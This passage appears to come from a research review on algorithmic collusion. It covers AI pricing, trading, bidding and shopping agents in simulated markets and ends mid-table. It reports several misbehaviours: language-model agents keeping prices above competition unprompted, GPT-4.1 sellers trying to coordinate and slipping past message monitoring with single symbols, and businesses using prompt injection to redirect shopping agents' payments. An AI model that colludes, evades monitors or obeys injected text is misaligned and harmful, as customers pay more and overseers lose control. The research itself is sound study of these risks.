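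If half the trades are purchases that raise the price by 2% and half are sales that lower it by 1%, the price rises relative to fundamental value by about 0.5% per round, doubling in about 142 rounds. Foscari and colleagues prove that a common learning method, which repeatedly adjusts each side's strategy in the direction that raises its reward, reaches this kind of overpricing in finite time. They also prove that agents that maximise long-run wealth have the same incentive as agents that look one round ahead.

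Foscari and colleagues also use square-root price impact, but they expect similar results from any rule under which purchases raise the price and sales lower it. Three other assumptions matter more. Neither side can borrow or sell short, so both always hold shares and benefit when the price rises. No fundamental trader sells when the price is too high. Gains count even if nobody can cash them in. The total cash in the game never changes, so if the shares finally paid out their fundamental value, the two sides together would have gained nothing from the overpricing. The model is most relevant to funds that reward an AI system for the market value of its portfolio.

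### Long training, few speculators and victims who never learn

Q-learners need a lot of experience. Suppose a program distinguishes 10 values of today's asset, 10 of yesterday's, 30 prices and 15 possible orders. Its table has 45,000 entries, and trying each one 100 times would take at least 4.5 million periods. That is 18,000 years if a period is a trading day, or about nine months if it is a second. Real markets change in the meantime. A firm could train its program in a simulator, but the program would then learn to coordinate with simulated rivals, and real rivals may behave differently.

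Goldstein is less worried about applying laboratory results to real markets when the subjects are algorithms rather than humans, because an algorithm has no awareness of which setting it is in. But the laboratory and the real market can still differ in ways that affect what the algorithm learns. Dou and colleagues describe their first study as qualitative and a proof of concept.

Collusion is also harder to sustain with more speculators. In the Kyle example with a fixed λ, two traders can sustain a cartel by threatening permanent competition if their discount factor is above 0.53, but ten traders need one above 0.75. Dou and colleagues also find in theory that collusion weakens as the number grows. Having many learning traders may cause other problems, though. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained traders with neural networks in a market calibrated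 to realistic returns. When many of them learned at once, each trader's random exploration disrupted the others' learning, and profits, price efficiency and liquidity all fell.

The investors who lose money in these simulations never change their behaviour. For Kyle's noise traders this can be reasonable, since someone who needs cash today or wants to hedge a risk may accept a small loss. The assumption is harder to defend for feedback investors who buy into one bubble after another. People in Porter and Smith's laboratory markets learned not to do this after only two experiments. If real feedback investors learned as quickly, speculators who plan ahead would have to keep finding new ones to profit from.

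## Price-setting agents: high prices with and without punishment

High prices, like the small orders of Dou and colleagues' speculators, can come from a threat of punishment or from a learning error. Researchers have tested more directly which cause applies when firms let software set their prices.

### Two firms and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms, each with a Q-learning program that sets its price. A unit costs 1 to make. Both firms name a price at the same time, p₁ and p₂, and customers then buy from one of them or from neither. Firm 1's share of the customers is

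e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A price cut wins customers gradually, because some of them still prefer the other firm's product. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (Nash equilibrium) | 22.3 each |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly price) | 33.7 each |
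| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 41.0 and 20.2 |

A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. If two separate firms charged that price, either could raise its profit by 7.3 for one period by undercutting the other. If the rival then went back to the Nash price for good, the firm that undercut would earn 11.4 less in every later period than if both had kept the monopoly price, so undercutting would be unprofitable overall for a firm with a discount factor above about 0.4.

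Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index:

profit index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. The programs had a discount factor of 0.95 and could choose among 15 prices, from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. They remembered only each firm's last price, which makes 225 situations and a Q-table of 3,375 entries. Training continued until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more. The index was then between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning settings, and 0.85 in the case studied most closely. It was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

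To find out why the programs didn't undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and so did the first program as soon as it could choose its price again. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both prices therefore fell below the forced price, which would not happen if the market were simply returning to its earlier prices. The punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the program that was forced to cut 3 to 4% of its discounted profits.

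### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4. The agents knew their cost and saw the prices of the last 100 periods, along with their own sales, profits and notes. Nobody told them the demand formula or that the competitor was a program. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or retaliating.

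Within 300 periods, prices were above the Nash level under both versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. The first version, which contained a warning not to undermine profitability, led to profits close to those of a monopoly, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would choose. The second version stated that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69. A rerun of the first version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 gave an average price of 1.79 and a profit of 27.2 (an index of 0.43). Unlike the Q-learners, these agents needed no training in the market, so a firm could start using one immediately.

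Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of punishment. The agents sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned one. When the researchers replaced an agent's plan with such a sentence, its next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. When a rival's price had been higher by 1, the agent's next price was higher by 0.10 under the first prompt and 0.02 under the second.

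The inserted sentences are good evidence that fear of a price war raises prices, but they don't show that the rival would have started one. The price correlation is weak evidence of retaliation. A firm that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a competitor does, because its most profitable price is now lower.

### High prices without a threat

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Calvano and colleagues use the term only for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedies differ. A single better algorithm can end high prices that no one enforces, but if rivals punish price cuts, an authority has to remove the threat of punishment.

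A high price can come from a fixed rule. An agent that always sets its price at twice its cost would charge 2.00 in this market, slightly more than a monopolist would, whether it had ten competitors or none.

High prices can also come from a learning error, such as the over-pruning by Dou and colleagues' traders. Calvano and colleagues cite an older case, in which Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learners choose how much to produce. The Q-learners produced less than the competitive level, which looks like collusion, but they produced even less when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Without memory or a stake in future profits, they could not have been deterred by the threat of punishment, so they must have failed to learn the best quantity.

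Language models add a third possibility, because they tend to anchor on particular numbers. Suppose we express every amount in a currency worth a tenth as much. The cost becomes 10, and the Nash and monopoly prices become about 14.7 and 19.2. Only the units have changed, so firms that respond to the market should also multiply their prices by ten. But an agent that adds 0.50 to its cost goes from 1.50, slightly above the Nash price, to 10.50, far below it.

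### An audit for enforcement

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, designed an audit to tell these cases apart. In the pricing game and Kyle's trading market, they applied it to Q-learners, language models they trained by reinforcement learning, and language models that only followed a prompt.

The central test starts by copying a running market, including each agent's history and notes and all the random numbers still to come. In one copy, the program forces an agent to deviate for one period, and then both copies continue. Because both use the same random numbers, any later difference between them should come from the deviation.

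Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and in one copy the program makes firm A charge 1.63, a cut of about 10%. In the next period firm B charges 1.81 in the untouched copy and 1.63 in the other. B has lowered its price by 0.18 in response to a cut of 0.18, so the response is 1 per unit. If A has meanwhile gone back to 1.81, the demand formula gives these profits for A:

| | Period of the cut | Next period |
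|---|---|---|
| Untouched copy | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Cut, and B matches it | 36.7 | 23.0 |
| Cut, and B ignores it | 36.7 | 32.8 |

A gains 3.9 from the cut, then loses 9.8 if B matches it, but keeps the 3.9 if B ignores it. The audit adds up such differences over several more periods, with a discount factor of 0.95.

B may lower its price in response to A's cut without punishing A. If B only maximised its current profit, its best price would fall from about 1.62 to 1.54 when A cut its price from 1.81 to 1.63, a response of roughly 0.4 per unit of A's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is significantly above this baseline and the cut is unprofitable for A.

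The audit also uses placebos, agents that can't be colluding. Some trade alone, and others are instructed or trained so that only the current period counts. If a placebo reaches the same high price, a threat of punishment isn't needed to explain that price.

As a further check, Tran and Yu change the market's scale by multiplying the currency by ten, or by changing the amount of noise trading and the number of traders. In the trading market, two copies of Qwen3-8B placed orders of nearly the same size when there was four times as much noise trading. On an index where 0 is Nash and 1 is a cartel, the pair scored −5.1 with less noise trading and 1.4 with more. If the pair had been playing an equilibrium, collusive or not, its score would have been the same in both cases.

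Positive controls test whether the audit detects punishment when it exists. In the pricing game, Q-learners responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found. Pricing agents instructed to punish also responded strongly, at 1.72 per unit of the initial cut.

The controls also showed that when traders could see only the total of all orders, even those instructed to punish had no significant response to a deviation. Of the audit's 140 tests on traders without such instructions, 116 were run under this condition, so finding no punishment in them means little. The other 24 tests also found no punishment, but they are more informative because traders could see each other's orders, and under that condition traders instructed to punish did respond clearly.

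Q-learners also behaved differently in the two markets. In the noisy trading market, they traded at close to the cartel's level, with an index of 0.86, but the rival didn't react when one of them deviated, and the deviation gained about 23% of a period's Nash profit. When Tran and Yu changed the learning rule so that it also corrected the values of orders the program hadn't placed, the index fell to about zero, which confirms that over-pruning had caused the restraint. With very little noise, the rival did respond to a deviation, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

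### What an agent learns from its training partner

Most of the trained language models were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba. Before training, it typically charged 8.60 for a product that costs 1 to make. Tran and Yu trained it in groups of eight sessions, each 16 periods long. They scored each price by the profit from its own period plus the discounted profits from later periods, and the training made prices that scored above the group's average more likely. The agents learned very different behavior depending on their competitors.

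Against copies of themselves, the agents learned to charge a fixed markup of 0.50 over cost almost every time. They did not respond when a rival cut its price, and they kept the same markup when a change of currency raised the cost to 10, charging 10.50. Their price in the original currency is close to the Nash price of 1.47 only because a markup of 0.50 happens to suit that scale.

Another partner played tit-for-tat by copying the agent's last price. Undercutting this partner won customers for only one period before it matched the cut, so the agent learned to keep its price high. When Tran and Yu paired the trained agent with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the Nash profit, but neither reacted when the other cut its price. The agent had learned to avoid cuts that would be punished, but it never had to learn how to respond to a cut because tit-for-tat never cuts first.

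The last partner, a cheater, charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10 to 25% in about half the periods. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which required responding with a price at least 0.1 below both the cheater's price and the Nash price. The agent learned to match the cheater's last price and never learned to start a price war. Matching was immediately profitable because the cheater usually went back to the monopoly price.

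In seven of nine training runs, a pair of such agents also settled at about 2.00, with nearly the same profits as the pairs trained against tit-for-tat. But in these pairs, each copy fully matched a 10% price cut by the other. The copy that cut first lost money by doing so in four of the seven pairs, though only narrowly in two, so four of the nine runs produced enforcement. In the other three pairs, the copies took turns charging the lower price, and the one that cut first had the lower price often enough to profit from the cut. In the remaining two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

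Even the successful pairs enforce high prices only weakly. A firm that cuts its price by 10% from 2.00 gains 0.395 of a period's Nash profit, and loses 0.434 when its rival undercuts it in return. If the firms then keep taking turns charging the low price, the cut is unprofitable only if the discount factor is above 0.395 / 0.434, or 0.91. A 20% cut is clearly unprofitable, but a 5% cut is profitable even if the rival matches it, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both firms earn more at 1.90.

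The price war would have earned the agents more than matching, but they chose it only between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to use the war in 49 of 50 runs, though with about thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced the language model to start a war after one cheat in ten, and included the results in its training, it learned to use the war in all four runs. Copies from only one of these runs also used it against a 10% cut from the price they had settled on. The others mostly used it only in circumstances like those of their training, for example early in a session.

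### What foresight contributes

Tran and Yu repeated the training with a discount factor of 0. The table shows one run of each kind, with the agent paired with a copy of itself. The last column shows what a firm earned over nine periods from cutting its price by 10%, as a share of one period's Nash profit.

| Training partner | Discount factor | Price | Response to a 10% cut, per unit | Gain from the cut |
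|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Itself | 0 | 1.47 | 0.03 | −0.19 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 1.48 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Cheater | 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Cheater | 0 | 1.50 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Near the Nash price, an agent that cuts its price loses money even if its rival doesn't react, so the losses in the rows for short-sighted agents are not evidence of punishment.

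Foresight made no real difference in self-play, because there was no systematic cheating or retaliation to foresee. Against the other two partners, foresight raised the price from about the Nash level to above the monopoly level. But enforcement appeared only when the agent had foresight and its partner cheated.

The short-sighted agents might have ignored price cuts only because they started from a lower price. To rule this out, Tran and Yu held both firms at 2.00 for eight periods before the cut. The far-sighted agent trained against the cheater again matched the cut in full, while its short-sighted counterpart lowered its price by only 0.11 for each unit of the cut. The contrast was less clear in another model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose short-sighted version also followed cuts in some situations.

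Foresight has a more gradual effect among Q-learners. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit index fell from 0.85 to 0.16. Most of that remaining 0.16 comes from the price grid, because two firms charging the first grid price above the Nash price would already score about 0.12. The index rose slightly again at lower discount factors, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning. Programs without memory of past prices also earned little extra profit, because they could not punish a rival for an earlier price cut.

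Instructing an agent to be impatient is different from setting a discount factor in training. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit now is always better than profit later, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that sentence. With the sentence, the agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. This instruction would not have helped a regulator or firm prevent high prices.

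### Prompted agents and the limits of the evidence

Of the nine models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have lowered it by 0.37. A version told to consider only the current period did not punish the cut. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit, at 1.14 times the Nash profit, was not significantly above the Nash profit.

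Several other models charged high prices without punishing anyone. Using their own prompt, Tran and Yu changed the currency in seven set-ups, which shifted the price index in six of them. Qwen3-8B's index, for example, fell from 1.86, far above the monopoly price, to 0.98, about the monopoly price.

The audit also weakens the earlier evidence from price correlations. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, told to care only about the current period, still tended to charge more after its rival charged more. Its coefficient was 0.21, twice the larger coefficient that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4. Written plans are no better as evidence, since some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their answers but never retaliated. Tran and Yu did not audit GPT-4, so nobody knows whether the agents in the original experiment would have punished a price cut.

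These results come from markets with two firms. The trained language models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a company would probably use. They practised against scripted partners for at most a few hundred rounds. Four successes in nine runs are compatible with a true success rate from 14% to 79%. When other small models were trained against the same cheater, three of nine pairs enforced a high price. All three runs of Qwen3-0.6B enforced a high price when trained with a different algorithm, though one of them failed when Tran and Yu repeated the test.

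Some of the learned behaviour also depended on the currency units. When these were changed tenfold in the four runs that had produced enforcement, the high price persisted fully in one run and mostly in another. In the other two, most sessions ended with both firms charging about their cost.

The audit forces a deviation that lasts only one period, so it would also miss punishment by an agent that tolerates a single price cut and retaliates only against repeated ones. It requires a market that someone can copy. For an agent already working in a real shop, an auditor would have to build a replica of its market or compare price cuts across similar markets, and the results would be less certain.

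## Agents that bid in auctions and buy in online marketplaces

Auctions are useful for finding out how much of a market's result comes from its rules and how much from the software that trades in it, because an auctioneer can change the rules while keeping the same bidders.

### The best bid under two rules

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction.

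Suppose two bidders compete for an item. Each knows its own value for it and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at $60 gains nothing by bidding $60, so it has to bid less, which economists call shading. If the rival always bids half its value, a bid of $30 wins 60% of the time and earns $30 when it does, or $18 on average. Bids of $20 and $40 both earn only $16. For a value v and a bid b of up to $50, the expected profit is

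(v − b) × 2b / 100,

which is highest at b = v / 2. Bidding half is thus the best reply to a rival who bids half, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In a second-price auction, the best bid for a bidder who values the item at $60 is $60, whatever the rival bids, because the bid determines only whether the bidder wins. If the rival bids $55, a bid of $50 loses an item the bidder could have bought for $55. Bidding $70 against a rival's $65 means paying $65 for an item worth $60. If everyone bids optimally, the seller earns $33.33 on average under either rule.

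When bidders shade their bids, offering less than the item is worth to them, the item may not go to the bidder who values it most. If one bidder values it at $80 and bids $40, while another values it at $60 and bids $50, the second bidder wins and $20 of value is lost. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) simulated such auctions among AI models and found that the losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. That analysis assumes that bidders have reached an equilibrium, which learning programs don't always do.

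### Q-learners that bid a quarter of the value

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid against each other in 1,000 runs of a million auctions each. The item was always worth 1 to both programs, which could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A coin toss decided ties. If both programs bid the same low amount, either can gain by bidding slightly more, so theory predicts that both will bid 0.95 in a one-off auction under both auction rules.

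In second-price auctions the programs settled on 0.95. In first-price auctions the seller received only 0.24 on average, so each program earned about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 under full competition.

The programs had a discount factor of 0.99 but no memory of earlier auctions. Each Q-table had 19 entries, one for each bid, so a program couldn't punish a rival for outbidding it. The low bids came from the way the programs updated those entries.

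Suppose both bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average, leaving aside the value of later auctions. Program A then tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches to that bid. Program B now always loses, tries other bids and eventually also settles on 0.35. Both then earn 0.325 on average. A's entry for 0.35 falls towards 0.325, but its entry for 0.30 is still about 0.35, because A last used that bid when B was using it too. A therefore returns to 0.30. If B tries a low bid at about the same time, both can settle on a low bid again until one of them tries another.

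In a second-price auction, a program that beats a rival's bid of 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. Bidding just above the rival saves it no money, so the next tie tends to be at a much higher bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for why the programs compete in second-price auctions. The programs also competed fully when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids weighted heavily towards the losing one. That auction, unlike a second-price auction, has no best bid that is independent of the rival's, so full competition doesn't require one. In second-price auctions, programs that started at 0.40 and experimented enough climbed back to the competitive level, which suggests that they don't bid high just because they never discovered low bids. An artificial push towards low bids did lower bids in second-price auctions, which supports the explanation based on small steps.

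### How independent learners become coupled

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains this kind of cycle more generally. Even if two programs experiment independently, each one's earnings depend on what both do, so their estimates become wrong in the same way at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

The main example is a game in which two players each have $2 and can keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, and the players share it equally. If g is 1.8, they get $3.60 each when both invest and $2 each when both keep their money. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does, yet Q-learners invested most of the time.

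One program eventually learns, by experimenting, that keeping the money pays $3.80 while the other invests. Once it switches to keeping the money, the other soon follows, and the estimated value of keeping it drops quickly. Neither program now tries investing often enough to learn that investing alone pays only $1.80. Both therefore retain their estimate of investing from when they both invested, which leads them to invest again.

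For programs that start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this can last only if the share of random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g) / g).

With g = 1.8 the limit is 67%, far above the 10% or less that researchers usually choose. With g = 1.1 it is just under 10%. Planning isn't necessary, since in one of their pricing examples two firms with a discount factor of 0 can also keep charging a high price. The wrong estimates last for the same reason as when Dou and colleagues' traders over-prune, but they come from the rival's changing behaviour instead of bad luck.

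### Revealing the bid needed to win

The auctioneer can fix this by telling bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then correct all 19 entries at once. After both programs have moved to 0.35, the entry for 0.30 falls because that bid would have lost, so the programs don't return to it. In 500 runs of the first-price auction with this information, bids ended close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders the same information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

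Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version of this. Suppose each player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A program that updates its estimates for all actions equally fast will learn that strategy, provided the other players keep trying every action occasionally. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with memory might use the extra information to coordinate. The remedy fails if bidders ignore the information.

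Later experiments suggest that the auction rule's effect is less reliable. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the low bids depend on the initial values in the Q-table. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the rule had almost no effect on revenue when the bidders were Q-learners with constant valuations, and the number of bidders mattered more. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used either of two other learning methods. First-price auctions earned more when bidders used pacing algorithms, which spread a budget over many auctions. An auctioneer therefore can't choose the better rule without knowing what software the bidders use.

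### Advertisers that divide the market

Second-price rules don't protect a seller if bidders can stay out of some auctions. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that compete for three search keywords: each advertiser's brand name and a neutral word. A click is worth a random amount between 1 and 2, and the auctioneer's minimum price is 1. An advertiser's chance of a click is 100% on its own brand name, 60% on the neutral word and 20% on its rival's brand name.

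A Q-learning program chooses which keywords to bid on and always bids the full value of a click. Bidding on all three keywords is the best strategy, because winning never costs more than the click is worth. More than half of the 50 runs ended with this strategy, but in 18 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand name.

Dividing the market doubles each advertiser's profit, from an average of 0.3 per round when both bid on everything to 0.6 when each stays off the other's brand name and buys clicks on its own at the minimum price. An advertiser that bids on its rival's brand name gains only about 0.03, while the rival loses 0.33. The small gain makes this move hard to discover. When an advertiser does make it, both return to bidding on everything and then gradually go back to dividing the market.

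### Language models as bidders

Many language models bid badly in auctions, even though they can read the rules instead of learning them from a million auctions. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions with three copies of the same model, each given a random value for the item between 0 and 49. In a first-price auction, the best bid is then two-thirds of the bidder's value. The table gives the average distance from the best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The figures for people are reconstructed from published experiments.

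| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

The three larger models without extended reasoning did worse in first-price auctions, as people do. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it bids, bid almost perfectly under both rules. These were one-off auctions, so the results can't show whether such a good bidder would also learn to keep bids low when it faces the same rival repeatedly.

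Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) studied bidding errors in second-price auctions in *Engineering Simplicity*. The four models they tested bid below their values by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to preserve a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction but pointless in a second-price one.

They then replaced the sealed bid with a rising price. At each step, an agent only had to decide whether to stay in or leave, and the last agent remaining paid the price at which its final rival had dropped out. The payment rule is the same, but the right choice is easier to see. An agent that leaves gets nothing, and it can't do worse than that by staying while the price is below its value. The average error of Gemma 3, a model from Google, fell from $5.30 to $0.30, and the other three models also improved.

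Some changes to the wording also helped. Explaining what happens after a winning or losing bid, and stating that the bid doesn't determine the payment, reduced the average size of the errors from $3.20 to $1.29. Asking the agents to think about what their opponents would do increased the average size from $3.16 to $3.93. The best bid doesn't depend on the opponents, so this reasoning was only a distraction. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes, and more capable models left little to improve.

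### Sellers that can send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models coordinate when they can talk. Five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot of metal, and five buyers valued a lot at $100. Each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Matched traders traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price.

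All the agents in the table were copies of GPT-4.1. "Monitoring" means another agent watched the sellers' messages and could restrict them to five characters. "Pressure" means the sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission those with poor profit margins. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated as total profit divided by average profit per lot.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 |
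|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices and wrote more about coordinating. Some kept trying to coordinate after the restriction, using single symbols such as a downward arrow. But the sellers did not succeed as a cartel, since their average profit was lower with messages than without, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The estimates suggest that they lost many trades by holding out for higher prices.

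Agrawal and colleagues treat any price over $90 as above the competitive level. This is hard to justify because, with five buyers and five sellers, supply equals demand at every price from $80 to $100, and $90 is only the midpoint of that range. The effect of pressure also has a simpler explanation than collusion. Sellers learned from the message that management tracked the average price of their completed trades, so an agent could raise its average by refusing low-priced deals, even if it sold less.

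### A marketplace of agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft. The market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating. It searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives proposals and pays for one.

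A purchase that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If the items usually cost $15, a suitable meal for $14 gives the customer a benefit of $30 − $14 = $16, while a $14 meal without the outdoor seating the customer required gives −$14. Welfare is the sum of these benefits and is highest when every customer buys from the cheapest suitable business.

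GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this optimum when the program gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. Welfare was lower when agents had to search for themselves, but the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores amenities.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more, but this did not improve its results.

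Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and Bansal and colleagues report that it had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later proposals. Even in its best case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. This is satisficing in Simon's sense and also a failure to look one step ahead, because an agent that pays at once never learns whether a better offer was coming. It is less clear how much this hurt customers. In the related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical, and if the proposals were equally good too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one.

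Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some used fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The market rules were the same for all models, so these differences came from the agents' skill.

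Later studies have examined these biases in individual shopping agents. *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a test for order effects before it measures the model's preferences, because the choices of an agent that always takes the first option don't show how it weighs price or quality. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of a marketing cue by the price premium the cue can offset. It also found a strong bias towards the first option.

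A marketplace could stop rewarding speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. This would be fairer to slower businesses, but an agent that still picked the first proposal would be choosing at random, and its customer would be no better off.

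## Simulated sell-offs by AI investors

When many investment agents make the same decision at once, they change the price for everyone else who holds the asset, whereas a shopping agent that accepts the first offer mainly affects its own customer.

### From a shock to a sell-off

Suppose bad news lowers share prices, and many investors interpret it the same way and sell, which lowers prices further. That fall triggers risk limits, rules that require investors to reduce their holdings after a loss or when prices become volatile, and these forced sales lower prices again. The portfolio insurers in Kim and Markowitz's model followed such a rule.

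If the news lowers prices by 4%, and every 1% fall triggers sales that take off another 0.5%, the later rounds add 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on. In general,

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ),

where κ is the further fall that each 1% fall causes. Here κ is 0.5 and the total is 8%. With κ at 0.8 it would be 20%, and at 1 or above the rounds would never shrink. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, calls κ the loop gain. It grows with the share of the market that follows such rules, with the strength of their response and with price impact. The formula assumes straight-line price impact. Under a square-root rule each additional order moves the price less, so the cascade tends to die out.

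The theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines herding with two other channels: forecasts that change the prices they predict, and people's cognitive dependence on AI.

### Thousands of advisers who count as two

Independent decisions largely cancel out, as Cont and Bouchaud's model showed. If the decisions of N advisers have an average correlation of r, their average varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent advisers:

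effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, ten advisers count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand count as 1,000 / 500.5, or just under 2. The figure cannot exceed 1/r, however many advisers there are. This can happen even if advisers don't copy each other, since players in the minority game crowd together just by reacting to the same record.

Kohli estimates r for AI agents that give investment advice:

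r = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

H is the probability that two random clients use the same AI provider. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. c is the part of the models' views that all providers share. Kohli sets it at 0.48, following an estimate by Ross and colleagues. h is how much of an agent's view depends on the individual client, and Kohli sets it at 0.4. With these values, the correlation is 0.49 and the effective number is 2.0. Even if every client had a different provider, the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

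The value of h is assumed, and the result is sensitive to it. With h at 0.8, the same formula gives about six independent advisers.

### Runs on a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested Q-learners and LLM agents in the same model of a mutual fund, though never together in one fund. Fifty investors each own a share worth 1. Thirty of them choose between redeeming it now for 1 and staying, and the other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, because it can't sell them quickly at full value. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

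(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore redeem only if they expect more than 20 others to do so. Below θ = 0.5 redeeming is always better, and above about 0.77 staying is. Between these values, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both Nash equilibria.

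The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds. Their update rule has no term for future rewards, so they react only to immediate rewards. The LLM agents were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Each copy read the payoff rules and made one decision.

| Version of the game | Theory | Q-learners | LLM agents |
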